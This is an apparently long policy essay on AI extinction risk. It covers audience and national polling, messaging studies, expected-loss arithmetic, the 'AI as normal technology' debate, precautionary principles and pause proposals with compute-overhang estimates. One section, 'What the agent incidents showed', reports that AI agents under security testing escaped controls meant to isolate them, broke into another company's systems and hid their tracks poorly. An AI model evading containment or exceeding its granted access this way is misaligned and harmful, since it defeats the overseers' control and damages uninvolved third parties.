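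The median jumped because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 percent and 60–80 percent, and the researchers counted each answer as the middle of its range. With 89 people, the median is the 45th-highest answer. If 44 people are above 60 percent and the next person is in the range below, the median is 50 percent. If that one person moves up a range, it becomes 70 percent. The mean is therefore the better guide to how much the audience changed its mind.

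Some people in the audience raised their estimates during the evening, but this doesn't show how the public would react. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and they arrived with far higher estimates than most. In a large 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave 5 percent on a similar question that didn't assume companies would be unimpeded. About 180 people came to the talk, and 40 of those who answered the first survey did not answer the second. If unpersuaded people were more likely to leave early or ignore the second survey, the rise looks larger than it was.

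Because the study had no control group, we also can't tell how much of the change came from Soares's arguments. People may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous survey, and being asked the same question twice may suggest to them that their answer should change. The researchers could have randomly assigned half of the people who signed up to hear a talk on another subject first, and surveyed both halves at the same time. A survey a month later would have shown whether the change lasted. Soares was also studying the effect of his own talk, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the study.

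The newcomers' responses are more informative than the average. Nine of the 15 people who said they had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. The two groups had started from similar estimates. This fits with persuasion, because people who already know an argument have less reason to change their minds when they hear it again. But the groups are tiny, and people rated their familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known.

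It does not seem hard to get people to agree that extinction risk should be a priority. Before the talk, 93 percent of the audience already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement. Afterwards 96 percent did, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. In a national poll of 1,001 American voters in July 2023, 70 percent agreed.

### Do the warnings lead people to act?

Some people who want stricter rules for AI think extinction warnings are a poor way to get them. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that three years of prominent warnings have failed to mobilise the public. They say people avoid reminders of death, misjudge exponential growth, and struggle to care about a danger with no connection to their own lives. They recommend talking about jobs and children instead, hoping the resulting demand for rules will also reduce the larger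 risks. Two of the researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage people on AI risk.

Their main evidence is an October 2025 test of 18 messages on 1,063 Americans. Three messages covered each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs did best on average and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk came last or second-last among most groups, but fourth among 18- to 24-year-olds.

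The method forces people to choose, so they can't call everything important, but it yields only a relative ranking. Even the last-place message might persuade many people. The first-place message might lead hardly anyone to do more than click on it, since nobody in the test had to sign a petition or call a representative. The researchers' own focus groups also give reason for caution about the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

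Trippenbach and colleagues also note that online searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the pause letter and the extinction statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. The timing suggests that a story about a particular child interested people in rules more than a statement about humanity had. The psychological explanation, that frightening messages put people off, is shakier because the 2015 analysis of fear appeals counts against it. Witte's model suggests a simpler explanation, which is that most people could do little about the threat.

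If extinction messages interest the public as little as this test suggests, they are unlikely to distract people much from other concerns. Critics can't easily claim both that extinction talk preoccupies people too much and that it fails to interest them.

Ten months after the paper appeared, an extinction warning did spread widely, in posts by Jacob Coxon. Fortune (2026) attributes this largely to timing. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, there was no public backlash for him to draw on, and data centres had not yet become the political issue they were by 2026. This fits Trippenbach and colleagues' finding that people see AI as part of a wider set of pressures on their lives, and suggests that extinction warnings spread further when people already resent the industry for other reasons.

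Lawmakers in both parties noticed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the Democratic senator Chris Murphy described a "blind race to build a death machine first", and that Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually stresses the race against China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" and said that AI needed guardrails. Politicians can react to a viral post even if few voters have written to them, so these statements are evidence of attention in Washington but not yet of the mass mobilisation that the 2025 paper found lacking.

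### What the polls asked

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls from 2026. Each pollster asked a different question, and 55 to 77 percent of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

| Pollster | Dates | Sample | Subject of the question | Too fast, or slow down or stop | Democrats | Republicans |
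|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Use of AI in the US | 59% | 64% | 54% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What AI companies should do | 55% | 68% | 41% |
| Quinnipiac University | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | What AI companies should do | 77% | not published | not published |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Development of AI in the US | 64% | 76% | 54% |
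| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Advance of AI | 71% | 82% | 59% |

The CBS and Quinnipiac polls are the most useful to compare. Both pollsters asked what American AI companies should do and offered four similar answers, but only Quinnipiac mentioned evaluating safety.

| | CBS News/YouGov | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| What companies would stop or slow | "A.I. research and development" | "developing powerful AI systems" |
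| Condition attached | None | "until their safety can be evaluated" |
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Speed up | 7% | 5% |

The totals for stopping or slowing differ by 22 points, far more than the margins of error of 2.5 and 3.5 points, and 18 of those 22 points come from people who want companies to stop. Quinnipiac offered a stop with a purpose and an end, whereas the CBS version could mean giving up AI research for good. Quinnipiac also singled out powerful systems, so a respondent could choose "stop" without objecting to AI research in general. Campaigners who cite 77 percent as support for a pause, and opponents who cite 12 percent, should therefore say what kind of pause.

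Wording may not explain the whole gap, because the polls were about a week apart, in a month full of news about AI, and each pollster used its own sample. To measure the effect of the safety clause alone, one pollster would have to split a sample at random and ask each half a different version of the question.

For the same reason, the polls don't show how much the September alarm changed opinion. Fox's figure of 59 percent dates from January, well before Coxon's posts, and the three September polls include results both above and below that figure. The gap between the parties was 10 points in the Fox poll and 22 to 27 points in the autumn polls that published party figures. AI may have become a more partisan subject in the months before the November 2026 elections, though the questions differed here too. Even in the autumn, most Republicans in two of the three polls with party figures thought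 AI was moving too fast.

None of the five questions mentioned extinction, so someone who says AI is moving too fast may be thinking of jobs, children's homework or electricity bills.

Giving an opinion also commits people to nothing, and politicians care which opinions decide votes. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. They cite research suggesting that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions influence policy more than public opinion does. The survey predates the alarm of September 2026, so AI may have risen in the ranking since, but a large majority in a poll about AI does not show that it has.

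### Fear, trust and particular rules

A survey from the summer of 2023 comes closest to showing what kind of person wants strict rules. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 1,099 American adults. They measured perceived risk by averaging agreement, from 1 to 7, with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm the respondent, people in the USA and future generations. Agreement averaged 3.86 for extinction, just below the midpoint of 4, and 5.07 for harm to future generations.

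People who saw more risk were much more likely to support slowing AI down or banning its most advanced forms. An extra 1.6 points of perceived risk was associated with about 0.8 points more support for a slowdown and about 1 point more for bans, also on seven-point scales. A similar difference in trust in government was associated with only about 0.2 points more support for either. People who trusted AI companies were less supportive of a slowdown, but once the researchers accounted for perceived risk, trust in companies had no clear link to support for bans.

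Perceived risk therefore predicts support for rules better than trust in institutions does, but the comparison probably understates the role of trust. When the researchers added perceived risk to their model, the effect of trusting companies on support for a slowdown fell by about half, as one would expect if distrust of the companies makes people see more danger. Their measure of trust in government is also unusual. Two of its three questions are about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, and someone can believe they do without trusting them.

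Perceived risk differs from fear, and a German telephone survey of 1,506 people in June 2023 came closer to measuring fear by asking whether they feared that AI would become uncontrollable. About 40 percent strongly agreed and another 30 percent somewhat agreed. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) used the survey answers to build a statistical model of how the opinions were related.

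In the model, 48 percent of those who strongly agreed that they feared losing control thought the European Union's planned AI rules were not strict enough, compared with 17 percent of those who strongly disagreed. Fear of losing control accounted for 88 percent of the variation in opinions about strictness, but less than 1 percent of the variation in whether people wanted any legal requirements for AI. Opinions on that second question varied little, since 90 percent of Germans favoured having some requirements.

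On this evidence, frightened people differ from calm ones mainly over how strict the rules should be. That partly supports critics who think fear leads people to demand more regulation, but it doesn't show that stricter rules would be worse. The demand also seems poorly informed, since 77 percent of respondents had not heard of the EU rules, yet only 8 percent said they didn't know whether the rules were strict enough.

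Neither survey shows that fear makes people want strict rules. People who dislike AI may report both the fear and the wish for strict rules without one causing the other. The German analysis has no measure of trust in institutions, so it can't show whether trust would explain more than fear does. Settling whether fear is the cause would take an experiment in which researchers frighten some participants, measure participants' fear and risk estimates, and then ask them to choose between specific rules.

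### Violence

Averages over thousands of people can't reveal the most serious harm that extinction talk might do, which is to lead someone to threaten or attack people who work on AI. If warnings pushed one reader in a million towards violence, an experiment with 10,800 participants would almost certainly miss it. The evidence would have to come from individual cases, documented in court papers and careful reporting.

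If a suspect says he acted to prevent extinction, his statement is evidence of his motive, or of the motive he wants others to believe. It does not show that the warnings caused the attack, because a person already inclined to violence may adopt whichever cause is prominent at the time. Stronger evidence would be messages or purchases showing that his planning began with a particular warning, together with signs that he had no earlier interest in hurting anyone.

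## Can a disputed chance of extinction guide policy?

People reasonably buy insurance against house fires that will probably never happen. A mayor who evacuates a town over a one-in-five chance of a hurricane reasons the same way. Whether a small chance of extinction can justify a policy depends on the policy's downsides, how much of the danger it removes, and whether anyone can say how small the chance is.

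### The expected-loss rule

A measure is worth taking when the probability of the harm (*p*), times the loss it would cause (*L*), times the share of the risk that the measure removes (*r*), exceeds the measure's cost (*C*):

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Suppose governments are considering strict limits on advanced AI. All the figures in this example are invented except the world's population. The limits would cost the world $10 trillion in delayed medicines, products and wages, and would cut the risk that AI causes human extinction this century by a tenth. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, a loss of $8,000 trillion if each life is valued at $1 million.

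| Probability of extinction | Expected loss | Expected benefit of the limits | Cost | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.8 trillion | $0.08 trillion | $10 trillion | Not worth it |
| 1% | $80 trillion | $8 trillion | $10 trillion | Narrowly not worth it |
| 10% | $800 trillion | $80 trillion | $10 trillion | Worth it eight times over |

The limits break even at a probability of 1.25 percent, which is *C* divided by *L* × *r*. Two people who agree about everything else will disagree about the limits if one puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent and the other at 10 percent, even if neither is frightened or complacent.

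The break-even probability also depends on the other inputs. At $10 million a life, it falls to 0.125 percent. If the limits remove a twentieth of the risk instead of a tenth, it doubles from 1.25 percent to 2.5 percent. If the limits make extinction more likely, for instance by handing the lead to a reckless developer, they aren't justified at any probability, and the case against them gets stronger as the probability rises. People who are very worried about extinction therefore have the most reason to ask whether a proposed measure would work.

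Cheap measures are much easier to justify. A $5 billion inspection programme that removed only 1 percent of the risk would break even if the chance of extinction were about 0.006 percent, so it would be worth its cost at all three probabilities in the table.

In a comment on the AI critic Gary Marcus's newsletter, a doctoral researcher who studies AI risk suggested working out such thresholds first, since an estimate of doom matters only for a specific decision. A government would then need to judge whether the chance is above or below 1.25 percent, which is easier than estimating the chance itself. The threshold also helps separate reasoning from fear, because people who would support the limits just as strongly at 0.01 percent as at 10 percent are probably showing probability neglect.

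They might also be counting everyone who could ever be born. If future generations make the loss a million times larger, the break-even probability falls to about 1 in 80 million, and almost any precaution passes, so the rule is no help in choosing between policies. The reasoning resembles Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God.

### Can anyone estimate the chance?

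Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody has a sound way to estimate *p*. Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, a group that forecasters call a reference class. Extinction by AI has no such class. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

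A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Scientists can also use data from nuclear tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and how governments will respond, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

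That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which participants estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and tried to persuade each other. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events. On the invented figures above, a 3 percent chance justifies the limits but a 0.38 percent chance does not. A quarter of the experts said 12 percent or more, and another quarter said 0.25 percent or less. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

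A forecaster's past record can't settle who is right about very small chances. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1 percent. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two give the same answer 99 times in 100. On the remaining events the cautious one may exaggerate a risk ten-thousandfold, but when the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 1 percent scores almost as well as a forecast of one in a million. If the two answered different questions under a common logarithmic scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the better forecaster scored higher. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly a hundred thousand would be enough, which is still far more than anyone answers.

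Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who go into AI research tend to already believe that AI will change the world, and a forecaster's score can suffer far more from calling a disaster impossible than from overestimating its likelihood. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that estimates may also be biased downward, but they leave those reasons aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want to restrict others' freedom.

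Politicians and the public can easily forget how shaky the estimates are. Lina Khan, while chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. When Senator Bernie Sanders cited Geoffrey Hinton's warnings in 2026, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* added that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. That estimate would justify the $10 trillion limits at least eight times over, but it is one man's judgement.

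More careful modelling doesn't remove the difficulty. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a forecasting contest entry, Alex Bates allowed for uncertainty in each step of the argument for catastrophe and put the chance at about 1.6 percent. That is just above the break-even point in the example, but he warned that averages mislead when the inputs could be wrong by several factors of ten.

Even so, a government that refuses to estimate the chance still has to decide whether to adopt the limits. If it rejects them, it acts as though the chance were below 1.25 percent or the limits didn't work. The sceptical essay *Red teaming existential risk from AI* recommends dismissing long-range forecasts with low confidence scores, which in practice means treating the chance as zero. Postponing the decision also has risks, as *Radical Optionality* points out.

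Narayanan and Kapoor also face a version of this problem, because they claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. In a comment on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident of that if forecasts of extinction are so unreliable. He also did not think that the uncertainty settled the matter in favour of restriction.

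They still want governments to act, and recommend policies that make sense across a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. The $5 billion inspection programme would do some good in that case if inspectors also caught ordinary faults. Englander accepted this but wanted the policies to help if the risk is high as well. That is a harder test, because a programme cheap enough to be worth funding at a risk of 0.01 percent may be far too weak for a risk of 10 percent.

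Their political argument, which doesn't depend on arithmetic, is that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. An official who wants to ban the public release of certain AI models owes an explanation to the people who would have used them, and an expert's estimate of a 3 percent chance of extinction is a poor one. But a government that leaves developers alone also exposes people to a danger they can reasonably refuse to accept, so the principle supports objections to both policies.

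### If AI is an ordinary technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their own view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually and under human control. Their case against drastic measures has five premises.

1. Better AI methods affect society only after companies turn them into products and organisations learn to use them. After Edison opened his first power station, almost 40 years passed before electricity clearly raised productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, adoption is slower still.
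2. Catastrophe requires AI systems to have power as well as ability, and people can withhold power. They can audit and monitor systems, restrict what each one has access to, and build in automatic cut-offs.
3. Catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, is a "speculative" risk. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032. It was going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. A 10 percent chance of nuclear war, by contrast, depends on choices that nobody has made yet. Narayanan and Kapoor put misalignment with the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could help to show whether it is.
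4. Protection against a superintelligence and protection against ordinary abuses of AI often conflict. Licences and bans on openly downloadable models keep powerful AI in few hands, which would help to contain a superintelligence. If AI is ordinary, the same measures weaken competition, make many products depend on the same few models and their flaws, and shut outside researchers out.
5. Nobody can resolve this conflict by comparing probabilities, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor gave in 2024.

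They conclude that governments should aim for resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, and treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in its own right. They recommend research on how criminals use AI, mandatory accident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems, and stronger defences for power grids and other infrastructure. These measures would all help whatever AI turns out to be.

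The argument is weakest in the step from the fourth premise to the conclusion. Drastic measures do harm if AI is ordinary, but the lack of them could do more harm if it isn't. Narayanan and Kapoor describe the future they expect as the median outcome, but the median is a poor guide to insurance. People insure their houses even though a house doesn't burn down in the median year. Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that governments cautiously promote open models and competition, while conceding that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They are betting that AI is ordinary, though they decline to say how likely that is.

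The asteroid comparison also supports them less than it might seem to. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 even though its true chance of impact might be zero, and they could wait because the answer came years before the possible impact. With AI, as Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024, concrete evidence may come too late. Some of the uncertainty about AI is also like the uncertainty about nuclear war, since it depends on what rival companies and governments decide to do.

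The first premise offers little reassurance about people who want to do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. They argue that governments can guard the later steps of an attack, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Whether that is enough depends on whether defenders improve as fast as attackers, and Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals and power grids are badly protected now.

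They wrote that essay in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about danger. Thompson argues that AI able to improve itself would differ from every earlier technology. Cars changed the world, he writes, but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. Narayanan has since accepted part of this, saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework is right "unless and until" something breaks the continuity, such as AI that improves itself. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how likely such a break is and how much warning there would be, so their disagreement again depends on disputed probabilities.

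### What the agent incidents showed

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing security tests got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This is a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones, because these models did damage while they were still being tested.

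In September, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, they admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development, had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how fast AI would improve at hacking. They still see the incidents mainly as security failures, because known methods would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. They also think the incidents support their expectation of gradual change, since the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks.

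That last argument is weaker than it looks, because people only know about the incidents that somebody detected, and those will tend to involve agents that hid badly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) classes the incident as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for the failures that complex, tightly connected systems are bound to produce sooner or later. Such accidents are still worrying if the next system can do more damage.

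The incidents should therefore raise anyone's estimates of the chances that AI agents will break out of controls and that a leading company will neglect precautions. They are much weaker evidence about the chance of extinction. Breaking into a company during a test does not show that an agent could take over a power grid, resist being shut down or survive a determined effort to remove it. Those later steps account for most of the disagreement between someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.01 percent and someone who puts it at 10 percent.

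### Precaution without probabilities

Officials can use the precautionary principle to decide without an agreed probability. Its weak form allows them to act before they are certain. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments agreed that when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Few people object to this, and Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it, but it doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective.

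The strong form of the precautionary principle requires action. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead. The 2025 superintelligence statement comes close to this, since it would prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

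Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids inaction as well as action, and so gives no guidance. If a government bans nuclear power, its power companies may burn more coal, which also kills people. If it stops advanced AI, it may delay a cure for a disease, and if it doesn't, it may allow a catastrophe. Both choices threaten health, so the principle rules out both. Sunstein thought the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and overlook others, and fear helps determine which.

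Sunstein proposed a narrower rule for catastrophes. When the worst outcome would be catastrophic and nobody can estimate its probability, regulators should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this maximin. He added that regulators should still consider costs and check that the precaution doesn't create a catastrophic risk of its own.

The last condition is hard to meet in the case of AI. If restrictions could also lead to extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspect, or if people will need advanced AI to stop an engineered plague, then every option has the same worst outcome and maximin can't choose between them. Regulators could consider only realistic outcomes, as the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defended a similar rule in 2006, would. But calling one route to extinction realistic and another far-fetched already involves a rough estimate of probability.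 Without such an estimate, governments would have to prepare for every conceivable catastrophe, including an alien invasion.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that when a technology could affect humanity's survival, decision-makers should give more weight to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. He thought people may risk their own lives, but nobody has the right to risk the existence of humanity. He allowed leaders to take great risks to avert a supreme evil, but not merely to improve on a life that is already tolerable. On this view, even a 0.01 percent chance of extinction would rule out building superintelligence for the sake of faster economic growth, and the table above would be irrelevant.

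Jonas also wanted people to be afraid. Distant harm to future generations arouses no fear by itself, so he thought people had a duty to imagine it vividly enough to feel something. He recognized that a warning people heed will often look false afterwards, and he thought it unjust to mock those who had given it.

Jonas's argument is strongest against a company that risks everyone's life for profit, or for benefits that could wait. It is weaker when both sides prophesy doom, and it lacks a standard for how credible a prophecy has to be. Jonas wanted a science of long-range prediction to help judge that, but no such science exists yet for AI. Kapoor and Narayanan make a more modest demand, accepting that precaution is sometimes justified but wanting stronger reasons for a measure the more it rests on harms that haven't happened, burdens people who aren't the wrongdoers, or bypasses the legislature.

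### Nuclear war and pandemics

The 2023 extinction statement didn't use any of these rules. Its comparison of AI risk with nuclear war and pandemics is a good guide for governments only if the risks are similar in the ways that matter for policy.

| | Nuclear war | Pandemics | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible scale | Global | Global | Global, if the warnings are right |
| Must states cooperate? | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a system can spread across borders |
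| Mechanism | Well understood | Well understood | Disputed |
| Past cases | Two cities bombed in 1945 | Many, including 1918 and COVID-19 | None on this scale |
| What inspectors can look for | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Pathogens and some laboratory equipment | Chips and data centres, but software copies easily |

If the danger is real, the comparison is fair about scale. It is also fair about cooperation, because no country could protect itself from an uncontrolled AI system just by regulating its own companies. Narayanan and Kapoor object that accidents with AI products mostly hurt people nearby, so nuclear power, which had no arms race, is a better comparison. That may be true of a faulty hospital system, but the argument doesn't cover a system that escapes human control, which is what many of the signers feared. Even the agents in July 2026 did some of their damage at a company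 that had no part in the test.

The comparison is much weaker on how the harm would happen. Physicists can calculate what a warhead does to a city, and epidemiologists can measure how fast a virus spreads, but participants in the 2022 tournament had to imagine how AI might kill everyone. Suggestions included AI persuading the operators of critical systems to hand over control, and AI cooling the planet to make computers run faster. Without an agreed mechanism, governments can't easily tell which defences would work, so *r* in the expected-loss rule is as uncertain as *p*.

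As with AI, the chance that nuclear war or a pandemic would cause extinction is a matter of judgement, because both have killed vast numbers of people but neither has come close to killing everyone. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, and nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that they will, but governments still sign treaties and maintain hotlines to prevent one. The lack of a reliable probability is therefore no reason to ignore a danger, though governments can learn from the bombings of 1945 and have nothing similar for AI.

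How well controls work depends mostly on the materials involved. Kapoor and Narayanan note that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and even military confrontation, and was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. They say that AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are public and rivals can match the best models within months. Training the most advanced models does take large numbers of specialised chips, which is why the Future of Life Institute proposed a limit on computation in 2023. However, while a bomb needs about as much uranium as it did in 1945, a model of any given ability takes less computation to train as methods improve, so inspectors would have to watch more and more data centres.

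The dangers also differ in what people give up to control them. A country that dismantles warheads or stockpiles vaccines doesn't take away anything its citizens use at work or at home. Strict limits on AI would reduce the danger but also deprive people of better medicines and tools, so a government could rank all three threats equally and still be right to choose very different remedies.

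## Would a pause make the outcome worse?

Some people who take the danger of extinction seriously expect a pause to increase it, either because progress would build up or because someone worse would take the lead. Whether they are right depends on the kind of pause, and the proposals differ widely.

### Three proposals

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate, H.R. 10538 in the House). It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has set safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could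 go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could also face forced dissolution, which is how MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains the sponsors' term "corporate death penalty".

The boundary between the ban and the pause is unclear. In Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an AI counts as superintelligence if it can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. In their press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the AI has to exceed human performance in most domains. Some people would say that current systems already meet the summary's weaker test, in which case the permanent ban would apply to them.

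The bill's pause reportedly starts at 10²⁵ operations, the individual calculations a computer performs during training. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ to train GPT-4, a run it finished in 2022. The pause proposed in the 2023 letter would not have covered GPT-4, but the bill would stop a developer from repeating that run. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵.

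PauseAI, a campaign group that started in the Netherlands in 2023, wants a treaty to set up an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency would forbid anyone to train a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety can be guaranteed. The plan is stricter than it sounds, because PauseAI's definition of "more powerful" has included any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

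Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He says that pacing means making sure companies take enough time to make their models safe, and that it does not mean halting training. He describes three steps: each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlines a law instead.

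| | PauseAI | Sanders and Casar | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must stop | Everyone, under a treaty | Anyone subject to US law | Nobody, but frontier developers slow down |
| Above what level | GPT-4, or 10²⁵ operations | Reportedly 10²⁵ operations | The most capable models, with no figure |
| For how long | No fixed length | No fixed length, and superintelligence permanently | No fixed length, but he hopes to gain a year or two |
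| Who checks | An international agency | A new federal department | Outside evaluators, then government |
| What ends it | Guaranteed safety | The department has rules and reviews in place | No stated end |

Officials could end the Sanders and Casar pause quickly by writing lax rules, or make it last for years by writing none. PauseAI's condition is harder to manipulate but may be impossible to meet, since nobody can guarantee the safety of any complicated machine.

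Amodei's slowdown depends most on the companies' cooperation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself, whether or not Amodei is sincere. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the evaluators but says that companies have not given them the full access promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

### What builds up while training stops

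In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, held a debate on pausing AI. One of the main essays against a pause was *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* by Nora Belrose, who then led research on the inner workings of models at the nonprofit EleutherAI. She argued that a pause would make a sudden leap in AI's abilities more likely, weaken safety research and push development into countries with looser rules.

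A pause could lead to a leap in AI capabilities because of what people call overhang. Chips and better methods would accumulate while developers were barred from using them for training, and developers would use them all at once when the pause ended.

Suppose that every six months, developers double the computation in their largest training run and improve their methods enough to get 1.5 times as much from each operation. These round numbers are close to Epoch AI's estimates for the years up to 2024. Effective computation then triples every six months, so a developer that trains a new model every three months increases it by a factor of about 1.7 (the square root of three) each time.

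Now suppose governments stop all large training runs for six months. The table shows, under different assumptions, how big a jump the first model after the pause would be over the last one before it, and how far it would lag behind the model that developers would otherwise have had by then.

| What else happens during the pause | Growth in chips | Gain from methods | Jump at the end | Remaining delay |
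|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else slows | 2 times | 1.5 times | 3 times | None |
| Researchers can't test methods at full scale | 2 times | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | About 1 month |
| Companies also buy fewer chips | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | About 3½ months |
| Governments also freeze chip supplies | None | 1.2 times | 1.2 times | About 5 months |

If nothing else slows, the pause makes the outcome worse, because developers end up where they would have been anyway but get there in one step, and nobody gets to study the model in between. If companies buy fewer chips, the jump is smaller than an ordinary step and the pause gains three and a half months.

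The size of the jump therefore depends on how much new methods rely on large training runs, and on whether investors keep paying for chips that developers can't use for training. Investors probably would during a short pause with a known end date, because they would want chips ready for the restart. The chips also earn money by running existing models for customers. So a six-month pause may be closer to the first two rows, and an open-ended one to the third.

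A long pause is more dangerous if investors do keep buying. If nothing else slowed, effective computation would grow 81-fold over two years, compared with about sixfold under the third row's assumptions. Governments could limit the jump by setting rules for the restart, such as letting each new model use at most twice the effective computation of the last. Overhang is therefore mainly an objection to a pause that covers only training and ends without such rules.

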